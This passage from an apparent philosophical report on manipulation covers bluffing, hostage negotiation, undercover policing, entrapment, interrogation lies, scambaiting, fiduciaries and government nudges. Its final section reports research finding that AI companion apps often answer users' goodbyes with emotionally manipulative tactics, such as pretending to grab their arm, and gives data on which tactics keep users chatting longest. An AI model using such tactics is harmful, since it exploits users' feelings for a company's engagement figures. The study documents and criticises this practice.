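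Poker players can also leave easily, as Paolo could have done. A tenant who has to find a flat by Friday may know that landlords bluff, but she can't refuse to deal with them. Her knowledge does little to justify the bluff, because she would have had to accept the risk whatever she thought of it.

Rough parity is harder to define. It means that each side can use the same kinds of trick, and that the result doesn't depend too heavily on an advantage one side already had. It doesn't require equal skill, since a grandmaster may set traps for a beginner. How much parity we should demand depends on the stakes. The beginner loses only a game, but someone who buys a car every six years from a dealer who sells 300 a year may lose a month's wages. A website's users have no parity with its owner, because they can't redesign the page.

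Finally, the trickery has to serve a good that the participants share, including those who get tricked. Poker without bluffing would be dull for everyone, even the players who are bad at spotting bluffs. But a practice can be common without serving a shared good. If every gym hides its cancellation fee, customers may learn to expect this, but they get nothing from it that honest gyms couldn't give them.

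When all four conditions hold, nothing seems to count against the expected kind of trickery. Nobody thinks poker players should look for an equally enjoyable game without bluffing, or that they owe each other an apology afterwards. This is what we would expect if the convention defeats the presumption against manipulation. When the conditions hold only partly, as they do for most people buying a used car, the buyer probably still has a complaint, though a weaker one, and the dealer still needs a good enough reason for bluffing to outweigh it.

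Car dealers often say that their customers know how the game works. A dealer who believes this could put a notice in the window saying that his staff may lie about the lowest price they will accept. A poker club could post a similar notice about bluffing without losing any players.

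## Manipulating people who are doing wrong

Hardly anyone objects when the negotiator in Gibert's example gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. A car dealer can say that his customers chose to haggle, but the hostage taker hasn't agreed to anything similar, and the police aren't tricking him for the sake of a good that he shares.

The simplest explanation of why a negotiator may manipulate a hostage taker is that doing so wrongs him, but letting him shoot people would be far worse. Another explanation is *forfeiture*, which means losing a right through one's own wrongdoing. The hostage taker loses his right not to be manipulated when he threatens people, without agreeing to give it up as a boxer agrees to be hit. Gibert's own explanation is that the negotiator does nothing wrong in the first place, because manipulating the man infringes none of his other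 rights.

We can compare these explanations by having the negotiator manipulate someone else. Suppose the man will surrender if his mother asks him to, but she is too ashamed to call him. The negotiator keeps reminding her, truthfully, of the birthdays she missed, until she feels guilty enough to call. The same lives are at stake, so if they were the whole explanation, mother and son would have equally good complaints. But the negotiator seems to owe the mother at least an explanation afterwards, and doesn't seem to owe the son anything.

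Gibert could say that tormenting a distressed woman infringes some other right of hers. But then tormenting her son in the same way should infringe the same right of his, unless he has forfeited it. So Gibert may need to appeal to forfeiture too. Someone with the pro tanto view could say that the son's wrongdoing leaves him with almost no complaint, which is very close to saying that he has forfeited it.

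### Why this right, and against whom?

Gibert thinks forfeiture leaves too much unexplained. She asks why a man who takes hostages should forfeit his right not to have his reasoning made worse, and suggests that a right not to have his immediate projects thwarted would be more closely related to what he is doing. She also asks against whom he has forfeited the right.

Parmer replies that we could ask the same questions about arresting him. Locking him up does much more than stop his plan, and it isn't necessary to stop it, since the police could disarm him and hold him only until the hostages are free. Yet few people conclude that he keeps his right not to be locked up. Parmer expects the answers to come from a general account of how people should deal with wrongdoing and which social arrangements for doing so are defensible.

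This shows that manipulation isn't a special problem for forfeiture, but it doesn't answer Gibert's questions. Someone who finds forfeiture mysterious may find it just as mysterious in the case of arrest. A more direct answer is that someone who threatens innocent people loses his complaint against whatever it takes to stop him, within limits, rather than losing rights one at a time from a list. In this case, stopping him takes a remark about his manhood.

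The limits then need stating, because without them any wrongdoer would be fair game for any trick:

- *Necessity:* if the man will come out in return for an honest promise that he can see a lawyer, the negotiator shouldn't humiliate him instead.
- *Proportion:* a drunk who won't leave a pub at closing time is also doing wrong, but the landlord may not get rid of him by saying that his wife is dying.
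- *Who may act:* anyone may trick the man into freeing the hostages, because the aim is to stop him. If the aim is to collect evidence or punish him, only officials who answer to the public should do it.
- *Certainty:* the negotiator must have very good grounds for thinking that he is the person making the threat.
- *Bystanders:* his mother has forfeited nothing, so the negotiator needs a different and stronger justification for manipulating her.

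The necessity limit makes forfeiture less permissive than a simple defeated presumption. If an honest offer would work just as well on the captured bomber, her crime doesn't make it permissible for Irving to trick her. With this limit, forfeiture and the pro tanto view have the same implications for what he should do. They differ only on whether he has anything to regret after using a trick that really was necessary.

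The certainty limit also matters more than the hostage case suggests. Grubb (2023) reports in *Effective police negotiation* that the large majority of negotiators' work is with people in personal crisis, who often threaten to harm themselves rather than others. A man on the edge of a bridge hasn't forfeited anything, so a negotiator who plays on his pride to get him down has to justify this by the good it does him, and he may deserve an explanation once he is safe.

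### Going undercover

The philosopher Christopher Nathan develops a forfeiture account of police deception in *The Ethics of Undercover Policing* (2022). He argues that people can make themselves morally liable to some forms of undercover policing, much as an attacker makes himself liable to defensive force.

*Review of "The Ethics of Undercover Policing"*, in *Criminal Law and Philosophy*, illustrates the idea with Paul, an officer who spends months working his way into a ruthless criminal organisation run by Derek. Derek has no complaint against Paul's deception, but Derek's mother, who thinks the business is legitimate, does if Paul manipulates her to get promoted faster. Only preventing a much greater evil could justify manipulating her, and the police may owe her something when it comes out.

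The reviewer doubts that threatening harm is the right basis for liability. Suppose Dom designs a scheme that will help people evade more than $1,000,000 in tax next year. The loss is spread so widely that probably nobody will be noticeably worse off, so on Nathan's account Dom may be liable to hardly any deception. Or suppose Paul finds a computer logged in to all of Derek's bank accounts and could put him out of business today by emptying them. If the only aim is to remove the threat, Paul should empty them and stop lying. But the police would want him to keep lying until he has enough evidence for a trial.

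The reviewer suggests that undercover work is justified mainly by what criminals deserve. This would also explain why Paul may lie to Derek but not injure him, since punishing people matters less than protecting victims. But the explanation fits Paul better than it fits the negotiator, who would gladly let the hostage taker escape punishment if that were the only way to get everyone out alive. The police seem to have two aims, punishing wrongdoers and protecting victims, and what they may do depends on which one they are pursuing.

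Neither aim covers the "spy cops" scandal in Britain. As Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2024) recount in *Policing, undercover policing and ‘dirty hands’*, more than 150 officers infiltrated political groups over more than 40 years. Some deceived women into sex and fathered children while undercover. Joining a political group isn't a crime, and nothing the women had done could make them liable to be deceived in this way.

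### Stings and entrapment

In a sting, undercover officers give people a chance to commit a crime and collect evidence when they take it. *The Possible World Defense* (Blog of the APA, 2019) describes a case in which an FBI agent posed as a wife whose husband refused her a religious divorce, and so caught a group of rabbis involved in a plot to torture such husbands. This sting is easy to defend because the rabbis were already involved before it began.

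Other stings create the crime that is supposed to justify them, which is a problem for the forfeiture argument. If a man breaks the law only because officers manipulated him, then when they started he had not yet done anything to forfeit his right not to be manipulated.

*The Concept of Entrapment* (Hill, McLeod and Tanyi, 2017) defines entrapment without assuming that it is wrong. On this definition, a law-enforcement agent plans for someone to commit a type of act that is criminal, and procures the act by solicitation, persuasion or incitement. The agent also intends the act to be traceable to the target, so that somebody can prosecute him or threaten to. Asking a known dealer for heroin can therefore be entrapment, but the definition leaves open whether it is wrong. A journalist who tempts a politician into an embarrassing boast does something similar, but as a private person and without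 procuring a crime.

American courts use two tests to decide when entrapment is a defence. According to LibreTexts' *Entrapment*, part of a criminal law textbook, the defence concerns where the criminal intent originated. Under the *subjective* test, which federal courts use, the defence therefore depends on whether the defendant was predisposed to commit the crime before the government approached him. Under the *objective* test, which some states use, it depends on whether the police behaved in a way that would tempt a normally law-abiding person.

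*Sherman v. United States* (1958) shows the appeal of two tests for entrapment, one based on the defendant's readiness to commit the crime and the other on the conduct of the police. A government informer met Joseph Sherman at a doctor's office where both were being treated for addiction. The informer said his own treatment wasn't working and repeatedly asked for drugs until Sherman gave in. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because the prosecution hadn't shown that Sherman was ready to sell. His two earlier drug convictions were five and nine years old. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result but thought the Court should have asked whether the police had behaved acceptably.

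*Jacobson v. United States* (1992) concerned Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer who had ordered two magazines of nude photographs of boys while it was still legal. After the law changed, government agents wrote to him for 26 months in the names of five invented organisations and a fake pen pal. Some of the letters presented obtaining such material as part of a fight against censorship. Eventually he ordered illegal material from a catalogue the government had sent him. By five votes to four, the Court held that the prosecution hadn't proved he was predisposed to break the law before the agents first contacted him.

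Predisposition is the closest thing in the law to forfeiture, but it isn't the same. An official who would take a bribe but has never been offered one hasn't wronged anyone yet, so police who test him with an envelope of cash can't say he has forfeited his right not to be tricked. The better defence is that a plain offer barely interferes with his judgement, because he can just say no, as he should. That defence fails if the police plead with him for months or pretend to be in agony, which is the kind of conduct the objective test is designed to catch.

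Hill and colleagues don't rely on forfeiture. They cite Jeffrey Howard's argument that entrapment subverts people's moral capacities by making them more likely to culpably choose to do wrong. Howard concludes that entrapment is wrong, while Hill and colleagues conclude that it always has something bad about it but may still be right if it prevents great harm, or if it barely subverts the target's judgement and brings some smaller benefit. They think remorse may then be appropriate in serious cases, but not blame.

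Hill and his colleagues also use arrest as a comparison, but draw nearly the opposite lesson to Parmer's. He thinks a guilty man has no claim against being locked up, so no moral objection remains. They think the use of force is a bad aspect of every arrest, even a justified one. Both seem partly right. Police don't apologise to a burglar for arresting him, but they should let him come to the station voluntarily if he is willing, and they have to tell him why they are arresting him. Similarly, Hill and his colleagues think that an officer who does something morally bad owes the target an explanation and a justification.

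Some critics condemn all entrapment on the grounds that police, who are supposed to prevent crime, can't coherently set out to produce it. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi (2022) argue that this objection covers every case only if the police have an absolute duty never to create crimes. It's hard to see why they would. Police who buy one bag of heroin create a crime, but if the purchase lets them close down a business that sells a thousand bags a week, they prevent far more crime than they create.

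### Lying to suspects

In 1969, in *Frazier v. Cupp*, the US Supreme Court considered the case of a murder suspect who confessed after Oregon police falsely told him that his cousin had. The Court held that the lie was relevant but didn't make an otherwise voluntary confession inadmissible. English judges have been less tolerant. In 1987, the Court of Appeal quashed an arson conviction because police had lied to the suspect and his solicitor about finding his fingerprint at the scene.

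Forfeiture can't justify such lies in general, because the police are usually still trying to find out whether the suspect is guilty. Forfeiture doesn't justify arresting innocent people on reasonable suspicion either. We accept these arrests because the police couldn't catch many criminals otherwise, and we think the police owe something to the people they were wrong about. But an innocent man's detention ends when the police release him, whereas if their lies lead him to confess, the prosecution can use the confession to convict him.

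Deception can lead innocent people to confess. In 1996, the psychologists Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel asked students to type letters read aloud to them, and warned them that pressing the ALT key would crash the computer. The computer crashed without their pressing it, and the experimenter accused them of having done so. Among students typing slowly, 35% signed a confession. When a confederate claimed to have seen them press the key, 89% signed. At a faster pace, the lie raised the figure from 65% to 100%.

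In a *bluff*, a milder trick, the interrogator claims to have evidence that still needs testing, without claiming that it shows the suspect is guilty. In 2011, Jennifer Perillo and Kassin reported three experiments on bluffs. In the first, which reused the crashing computer, about a quarter of innocent students confessed when the experimenter used no trick, and well over half did when told that a record of their keystrokes would soon be available. The bluff raised false confessions about as much as false evidence did. A bluff ought to reassure innocent people, since the test will clear them. Students in the second experiment said they had expected the record to clear them, which made it easier to sign.

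In the third experiment, researchers accused students of cheating on a set of problems, and some of the students had cheated. The bluff again led more innocent students to confess. Guilty students confessed at such high rates even without the bluff that it could raise the rate only a little, so the experiment doesn't show how useful bluffs are against guilty people who are determined to stay silent.

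Admitting to hitting a key is much less serious than admitting to murder, so these percentages don't measure how often real suspects confess falsely. But they show that an innocent person's confidence in the truth can work against him. Police also have an honest alternative. A 2014 review by Christian Meissner and colleagues found that, in experiments, accusatory interrogation increased both true and false confessions, whereas open-ended interviewing increased true confessions without increasing false ones. If that holds in police stations, lying to suspects about the evidence fails the necessity limit as well as the certainty limit.

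Some interrogations pass both tests. Suppose a camera recorded a man driving off with a child, he won't say where she is, and the police falsely tell him that his accomplice is about to tell them. He is almost certainly guilty, and the child is still in danger. The police are also asking for an address they can check, not a confession. A man who doesn't know where the child is can't give them the right address.

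### Wasting a scammer's time

Scambaiters reply to fraudulent emails and phone calls, pretend to believe them, and keep the scammer busy for as long as they can. In *Scambaiting on the Spectrum of Digilantism* (2019), the philosopher Tom Sorell places the practice on a spectrum of online vigilantism, or "digilantism". He puts it at a different point from paedophile hunting, which exposes suspects publicly and which he considers open to many of the classic objections to vigilantes.

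There are good reasons to separate paedophile hunting from wasting scammers' time. A paedophile hunter accuses someone publicly online, with no trial and little chance to correct a mistake. Someone who keeps a scammer talking about a lost bank card can be fairly certain about him, because he has just asked for her PIN. She stops him from calling anyone else for half an hour without punishing him, and if she was wrong about him, he has lost only that time.

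Some scambaiters have persuaded scammers to make long, pointless journeys or pose for degrading photographs, then posted the photographs online as trophies. Protecting victims doesn't require this and so doesn't excuse it. If the aim is punishment, private individuals entertaining an audience shouldn't be the ones to carry it out.

The scammer may also have forfeited nothing, since he may be working under duress. In 2023, the UN human rights office cited estimates that criminal gangs were forcing at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. A captive worker still threatens the pensioner he calls, so it seems permissible to waste his time. But he may be punished for missing his targets, and he doesn't deserve to be humiliated.

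In November 2024, the British phone company O2 introduced "Daisy", an AI system that wastes scammers' time. Speaking in the voice of an elderly woman, Daisy answers their calls with rambling stories about family and knitting, and gives out invented bank details. O2 arranged for Daisy's number to appear on the lists that scammers use, so almost everyone who calls is looking for a victim. O2 said Daisy had kept fraudsters on the line for up to 40 minutes at a time.

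That figure describes only the longest calls, and O2 didn't show that anyone had lost less money as a result. There is better evidence that such systems can hold a scammer's attention. Piyush Bajaj and Matthew Edwards ran a month-long experiment in 2023, in which more than 250 real email fraudsters replied to automated scambaiters. The scambaiters that used ChatGPT got more replies and longer conversations than a control system. This protects people only if the scammers are short of time. A caller with a million numbers to try can't call anyone else while he is talking to Daisy, but if software makes his calls, Daisy takes up very little of his time.

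### Answering manipulation with manipulation

Scambaiters trick people who are trying to trick others, whereas health campaigners who use manipulation to counter manipulative marketing trick the marketers' victims. Wilkinson calls this second practice counter-manipulation, and his main example is the Californian advertisement with the wilting cigarettes.

Smokers haven't forfeited anything by being manipulated. If the advertisement reduces a tobacco company's sales, the company can't complain about methods it used itself, but its customers are in the same position as Derek's mother. Wilkinson doesn't claim otherwise. His argument is about their autonomy, in particular their *independence*, or freedom from other people's control.

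According to Wilkinson, a campaign could leave smokers more independent in several ways. It might make them suspicious of both sides or jolt them into thinking for themselves, or the conflicting messages might cancel out, so that smokers stop paying attention to either. In each case the campaign "de-manipulates" them, and it is hard to see what they have lost.

A campaign that only replaces one manipulation with another is harder to defend. Wilkinson defends it on the grounds that smokers end up healthier and no less autonomous, but this ignores who did what to them. If a thief has taken your wallet, and I take it from him and spend the money on vegetables for you, you are no poorer than the thief left you and probably healthier, but you could still ask why I didn't give it back.

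So the tobacco companies' conduct helps to justify a campaign that frees people from their influence, but does much less to justify one that replaces that influence with its own. Wilkinson warns campaigners that manipulative tricks could damage their reputation and lose them the public's trust. Health also isn't always people's top priority, and some would knowingly give up a little of it for cheap, enjoyable food. According to the University of Auckland's *Do public health measures really make us happier?* (2025), Wilkinson concludes in a later book that many public health interventions probably make people worse off and infringe their autonomy, without enough benefit to others to make up for it.

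Showing people how they are being manipulated is often an honest way to counter the manipulation. The American "truth" campaign, which began in 2000, did this by telling teenagers how tobacco companies marketed cigarettes. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues estimated in 2005 that the campaign accounted for about 22% of the fall in smoking among American school students between 1999 and 2002. Their study wasn't a randomised experiment, so the figure is uncertain. But if such a campaign works even half as well as they estimated, a health department needs a good reason to frighten smokers with an exaggeration instead.

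## Stricter duties for professionals, fiduciaries and the state

A health department that exaggerates to frighten smokers seems to need a better excuse than a woman who exaggerates to get her brother to quit smoking. Guilt trips are similar. If your sister says, "After everything we've been through, I'd be so hurt if you stopped coming to lunch," and you keep going, she has been a little unfair. If you want to stop seeing your therapist and she says the same about your sessions, so you pay for another six months, most people would think she had done something seriously wrong.

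Greenspan thinks the problem with manipulation is that it sets up unfair terms of social exchange. Other people's feelings affect how attractive our options look, and this is often sensible, since a friend's enthusiasm for a film is some evidence that it's good. Manipulators take more than their fair share of this influence. Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy whitewashing a fence until his friends pay him to let them do it. Greenspan compares manipulation to price-fixing. A cartel's customers still decide what to buy, but the sellers have secretly agreed on the prices.

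What counts as a fair share depends on the relationship. We allow a friend to cheer us up, or a teacher to hide her doubts about her subject so that beginners get interested. But such permission has limits. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and he would have had a serious complaint if they had mutinied while he was tied up. Similarly, a patient tells his therapist about his fear of letting people down so that she can help him with it, and this does not permit her to use it for other purposes.

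This account handles pressure better than Noggle's idea that manipulators induce mistakes. Greenspan describes an administrator who raises serious matters just before your class, looking so agitated that you tend to agree. Eventually you catch on and stop agreeing, so you no longer make a mistake. Greenspan thinks you still have a complaint, because you have to make up your mind while resisting his agitation.

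On the wider dispute, Greenspan is closest to the presumptive and combined views. She calls her objection "prima facie" and thinks people can waive or forfeit it. The objection also loses force if the terms were already unfair, for example when a subordinate has no open way to get what she needs.

The weakness of this view is that a relationship's accepted terms may themselves be bad. A daughter raised in a family where everybody uses guilt trips, for example, may never have known anything else. In one of Greenspan's examples, a boss describes every unpleasant task as an alternative to something worse he could have assigned, so that his staff have to treat him as a benefactor. They can see what he is doing, but they can't say so. This suggests that when people can't discuss a relationship's terms, there is reason to doubt that the terms are fair.

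### Undertaking to look after someone

Your therapist commits to putting your needs ahead of her own during your sessions, and you rely on this when you confide in her. Your sister never made that commitment. Her hurt feelings are a small but real reason for you to come to lunch. Your therapist's feelings shouldn't affect whether you continue therapy, even if she really would be hurt if you stopped.

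Breaking an undertaking is a separate wrong from manipulation. Suppose a financial adviser recommends the right fund but secretly takes a commission for it. Her advice is sound, but she has wronged her client by profiting from his trust. If she instead frightens him into buying a worse fund that pays her more, she has wronged him in two ways. A defender of the neutral view can accept much of this, since breaking an undertaking is wrong whether or not manipulation is.

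A *fiduciary* is someone legally bound to act in another's interest. In August 2025, in *Hopcraft v Close Brothers*, the UK Supreme Court considered car dealers who arranged loans for their customers and took commission from the lenders. CMS's *Secret commissions*, a law firm's note on the case, explains that fiduciaries must have taken on responsibility, in words or by their behaviour, for acting exclusively for someone else. The dealers hadn't done this, because they were trying to sell cars. As Trethowans' *Fiduciary Duties in Motor Finance* reports, the Court compared them to a wine waiter, who can recommend a bottle without owing the diner undivided loyalty.

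According to Exchange Chambers' *Supreme Court Clarifies Law on Commission Payments in Car Finance Cases*, the Court also held that a customer's trust or vulnerability doesn't create a fiduciary duty by itself. This seems right, because otherwise a dealer would owe fiduciary duties to any customer who was gullible. But it doesn't follow that dealers may take advantage of gullible people. One of the customers, Mr Johnson, still won under a law that protects borrowers from unfair relationships with lenders.

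A duty of loyalty alone doesn't forbid all manipulation by fiduciaries. Suppose a financial adviser's client wants to put his pension into his nephew's restaurant, and she dissuades him by making up a story about another client who lost his house that way. She is completely loyal, and he is better off. If she has broken an undertaking, it must be one to be honest with him. Her duty of honesty also means that the restaurant's awful prospects don't excuse her. They might justify the same story from his sister, but he is paying his adviser to explain those prospects to him.

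### What a doctor needs from a patient

A surgeon needs her patient's consent to operate, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that medical ethicists widely believe manipulation undermines the validity of consent. If they are right, a surgeon who manipulates a patient into an operation may wrong him again by operating without valid consent.

But not all manipulation invalidates consent. As Blumenthal-Barby reports, Faden, Beauchamp and King considered both how hard an influence is to resist and how much it interferes with the patient's substantial understanding of what he is agreeing to. If a doctor's disappointed look makes a well-informed patient slightly more willing to have a blood test, his consent is probably still valid.

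Blumenthal-Barby objects that people can make autonomous choices without understanding much. A patient can make his own decision to have a new operation even if nobody knows its risks yet. A second patient, whose doctor knows the risks and hides them to get his agreement, understands no less than the first, but the doctor has imposed her will on his.

Doctors also have a positive duty to help patients decide. Blumenthal-Barby wouldn't mind if her husband charmed her into taking out the rubbish, but she might object if her doctor charmed her into taking a drug. In one of her examples, a doctor who wants a patient at high risk of breast cancer to take a preventive drug tells her only how her risk compares with most women's. "Three times the usual risk" sounds alarming whether the usual risk is one in ten or one in a thousand. Blumenthal-Barby argues that even if the patient wouldn't mind this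 tactic, the doctor hasn't helped her choose according to her own values. An advertiser has no duty to help people decide, so the doctor's role makes the tactic wrong in a further way.

### Unequal power

Unequal power makes manipulation worse even if nobody has undertaken a special duty. If your sister owns the flat you live in, her remark about lunch is harder to shrug off, although she has promised you nothing more. A film star who could replace his therapist tomorrow has little to fear from her, but she still betrays him if she plays on his guilt to keep him as a client. So unequal power mostly makes an existing wrong worse, whereas undertaking a duty adds a new one. Unequal knowledge also makes manipulation worse, and it rules out the excuse that both sides can manipulate each other in the same way, since a patient can't mislead his doctor with selected statistics.

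English judges consider both trust and power in cases of *undue influence*, where they can cancel gifts and contracts that someone didn't freely agree to. In the House of Lords case *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), wives had offered their share of the family home as security for their husbands' debts, and later said their husbands had unduly influenced them.

Lord Nicholls explained that in some relationships judges presume that one person has influence over the other, and won't hear evidence against it. His examples were parents and children, guardians and wards, trustees and beneficiaries, solicitors and clients, and doctors and patients. Judges don't presume that the influence was *undue*, or they would have to be suspicious of every child's Christmas present to a parent. But if a client gives her solicitor her house, the solicitor has to show that she acted freely, and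 it isn't enough to say that she trusted him and wanted him to have it.

Husbands and wives aren't on this list, because affection often explains even large gifts between them. We tolerate the sister's influence for a similar reason, since it is a normal part of having a sister. But judges still take account of the power one partner can have over another. Lord Bingham thought that if banks followed certain minimum procedures, they would almost eliminate the risk that a husband had misled his wife about the loan, but would only reduce the risk that he had pressured her into it. Information protects people from deception better than it protects them from pressure by someone they live with. The UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) requires lenders to make such checks on couples whenever more than a trivial part of a joint loan will pay off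 one partner's debts.

Judges can cancel a gift without finding that anyone manipulated the giver. In *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002), Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, had given £297,005, almost 92% of the money he could readily use, to Susan Osborn, a neighbour who looked after him. He had suggested the gift himself several times, but she never told him how much it came to. The trial judge let her keep the money, but the Court of Appeal set the gift aside because Pritler hadn't made it after full and informed thought.

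Sir Martin Nourse quoted an 1887 judgment according to which courts do this as a matter of public policy, to prevent abuse of such relationships, and not because the recipient has done anything wrong. That policy makes sense because nobody else usually hears what a sick man and his carer say, and he may be dead by the time anyone asks. But it means that these cases don't show that the recipients acted wrongly. Mrs Osborn hid the gift from his family's solicitors, which looks bad, but she may only have been careless when she accepted it.

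### Acting in everyone's name

Citizens can't avoid their government as they can an annoying friend, and this power over them makes any manipulation by the government worse. A government also acts on behalf of all its citizens and with their money, so even someone who has never smoked can object to a campaign that misleads smokers.

Officials also have fewer excuses because they act for everyone. A hunch about what will make a friend happy may be a poor excuse for tricking her, but it's hardly any excuse for an official who tricks a million people. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Sunstein adopt a version of John Rawls's "publicity principle", which forbids officials to choose policies that they couldn't or wouldn't defend publicly to their own citizens. Officials needn't announce every use of a policy, so a police force can publicly defend using unmarked cars without saying where they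 are parked.

The principle is useful but not sufficient, because a popular government might be willing to defend frightening an unpopular minority with false rumours. Officials also need reasons that the minority could accept. Blumenthal-Barby suggests involving the public in designing methods and testing them on the public before use, which would at least let officials hear the objections.

Manipulation in politics, as in medicine, can add a further wrong. Voters authorise a government to act for them, so a government that wins an election by inventing a foreign threat undermines its own authority and can hardly cite its victory to justify the deception.

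The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Manipulatory Politics* (1980), defined manipulation as deceptive influence that makes people act against their putative will, which is roughly what they would want if nobody had interfered. The invented threat fits this definition, but the definition also makes it easy for officials to excuse deception. If smokers want to quit, deceiving them into quitting doesn't count as manipulation, and officials are the ones who judge what smokers want. The publicity principle is a good check here, since officials who really are carrying out people's wishes should be willing to tell them how.

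Politicians can also control people's choices without tricking or pressuring anyone. The political scientist William Riker called this "structuring the world so you can win". One example is gerrymandering, drawing electoral districts to favour one party. Gerrymandering isn't manipulation in the sense used in this report, but Greenspan's complaint still applies, because the party takes more than its fair share of power over what other people's choices achieve.

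Defenders of government nudges point out that someone has to decide which food goes at eye level in a public cafeteria, but this doesn't excuse every nudge, just as the crowded subway car didn't excuse Jones. Officials can sometimes avoid steering anyone, for example by drawing lots for the order of names on a ballot paper. When they can't sensibly be neutral, as in arranging a school canteen, they can choose openly, for reasons they are willing to give, and make it easy for people to choose something else.

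In 2020, England began to presume that most adults agree to donate their organs after death unless they opt out. Parliament had debated the change and the government had advertised it, so anyone who objects to the presumption can't easily say that officials tricked them. They could have said so if ministers had changed the rule quietly, hoping nobody would notice.

### Can a role license manipulation?

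Undercover officers, advocates and negotiators seem to have more freedom to manipulate people than the rest of us. In Greenspan's clearest examples of permitted manipulation, the target gives the permission, as when you let a friend cheer you up. She leaves open when a third party can authorise someone to manipulate you.

Applbaum argues in *Ethics for Adversaries* (2000) that a role ordinarily can't make it permissible to do what would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone selfishly cheats everyone else. In another country, Roland, people are just as selfish, but each appoints someone else to pursue their interests. The same cheating goes on, but everyone feels virtuous because they are only doing their duty to a client. It's hard to see how appointing each other could have made the cheating permissible. A promise to wrong someone has no moral force, whether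 the promise is to kill or to lie. Calling a lie "zealous advocacy" doesn't justify it either, because it's still a lie.

Negotiators seem to be bound by the same rules as the people they represent. If the conventions of haggling allow a man to bluff about the lowest price he'll take for his car, but not to hide an accident from the buyer, the same goes for his agent. Her loyalty to him gives her a reason to bargain hard, but it doesn't change what the buyer can complain about.

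Undercover officers are a harder case, because they may collect evidence by deception and private citizens generally shouldn't. But the deception is permissible mainly because of the target's conduct, and the role only ensures that the deceiver is trained, supervised and accountable to a court. The British officers who deceived women into sex had the same role, and it didn't make their deception permissible.

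Greenspan's discussion of "good cop/bad cop" interrogations also suggests that the target's conduct matters more than the officer's role. If a suspect has shown that he won't respond to straightforward persuasion, he may have no reasonable objection to the tactic. Otherwise he can resent it and has a complaint against the friendly officer as well as the hostile one.

Lawyers have a better argument. If they represented only people they believed, unpopular defendants might have nobody to speak for them. It may therefore be best for each lawyer to argue one side and leave the verdict to the jury. Applbaum replies that someone has to show how one-sided arguments lead to good results. Even if they do, he thinks it may be right to allow an action that it would be wrong to do, because the people who act are still the ones violating others.

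Suppose a defence lawyer knows from her client that a nervous witness is telling the truth. She could make him look like a liar by asking questions so fast that he stammers. A judge who can't tell when lawyers know a witness is truthful may have to allow fast questions, but that doesn't show that this lawyer should ask them.

The lawyer could reply that clients would stop telling their lawyers the truth if lawyers went easy on witnesses they believed. This is a good reason to test whether the witness could have seen what he describes, as she would for any client. It's a much weaker reason to exploit his stammer, since the jury learns nothing from that about what he saw.

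Applbaum thinks the best defence of some sharp tactics is fair play, the principle that people who willingly benefit from a cooperative scheme should accept their share of its burdens. A poker player who wins money by bluffing can't complain when someone bluffs him. This defence doesn't cover the witness, who has won nothing and may be there only because of a court summons.

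## Whether human permissions carry over to AI systems

If appointing a lawyer can't make it permissible to cheat someone, neither can appointing a chatbot. A landlord who may not lie to a tenant about damp may not have software do it for him. But people do have permission to do some fairly manipulative things. They may bluff at poker, look fascinated by a date's story about a parrot and trick a toddler into getting dressed. The *parity argument* for letting AI systems do such things goes like this:

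1. People may sometimes manipulate each other.
2. If a person may do something in certain circumstances, an AI system may do it in relevantly similar circumstances.
3. So AI systems may manipulate people when the circumstances are relevantly similar.

According to the second premise, an act can't be wrong just because a machine did it. That seems right. If a chess program sets you a trap, you have no more reason to complain than if a grandmaster had set it. The premise doesn't favour machines, because prohibitions on humans carry over to them too.

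It sounds odd to say that software "may" do something, since it's doubtful that today's AI systems have any duties. We can ask instead what companies and individuals may use these systems to do.

Nearly all the disagreement is about which circumstances are relevantly similar, and that depends on why the human act was permissible. If high stakes outweighed the wrong, they will usually outweigh it whoever acts. If a feature of the relationship, such as consent, known rules or a parent's responsibility, defeated the presumption against manipulation, we have to check whether the AI system's relationship with its user has that feature too.

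### Companions that flirt

Ben's feigned interest in the parrot was innocent partly because it was good evidence that he liked Ana. He was also taking a risk, since she could turn him down or pretend too. A companion app, which gives users an artificial friend or partner, would act fascinated by anybody's parrot. Its response is evidence of how the company built the app, and as far as anyone knows, the user can't hurt the companion by losing interest.

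A better defence of flirtatious companions is that they are fiction. A user who picks a brooding vampire from a menu knows the vampire is a character, just as a theatre audience knows the actors aren't in love. But if an actor came out after the play and told a woman in the audience that he would be miserable unless she bought a ticket for tomorrow, he couldn't excuse this by saying he was still acting.

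Companion apps quite often do something similar when users try to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to these goodbyes used an emotionally manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used one.

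The 37.4% includes some mild cases. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and some of the others may have been part of a role-play, because the researchers chose popular characters at random on three of the apps. Party hosts often say "You're leaving already?" too, and the guest learns that somebody would like her to stay. The app's user seems to learn the same thing, but the one certain to gain from her staying is a company that sells subscriptions or advertising.

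De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the tactics work. They had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye, then showed each of them one of six replies. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read a goodbye and a reply, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app. The table gives the averages.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Wish to stop using the app (out of 100) |
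|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or friendly goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Pretending to grab the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Complaining about not getting an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Begging the user not to go | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

Curiosity kept people talking after the companion hinted at one more thing, and anger explained some of the extra messages after its other replies. Enjoyment wasn't the reason in either case. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in three quarters of them the person said again that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even to a companion that had pretended to grab them. The hint worked best and didn't make people any keener to quit, so a company that relied on complaints would miss its most effective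 tactic.

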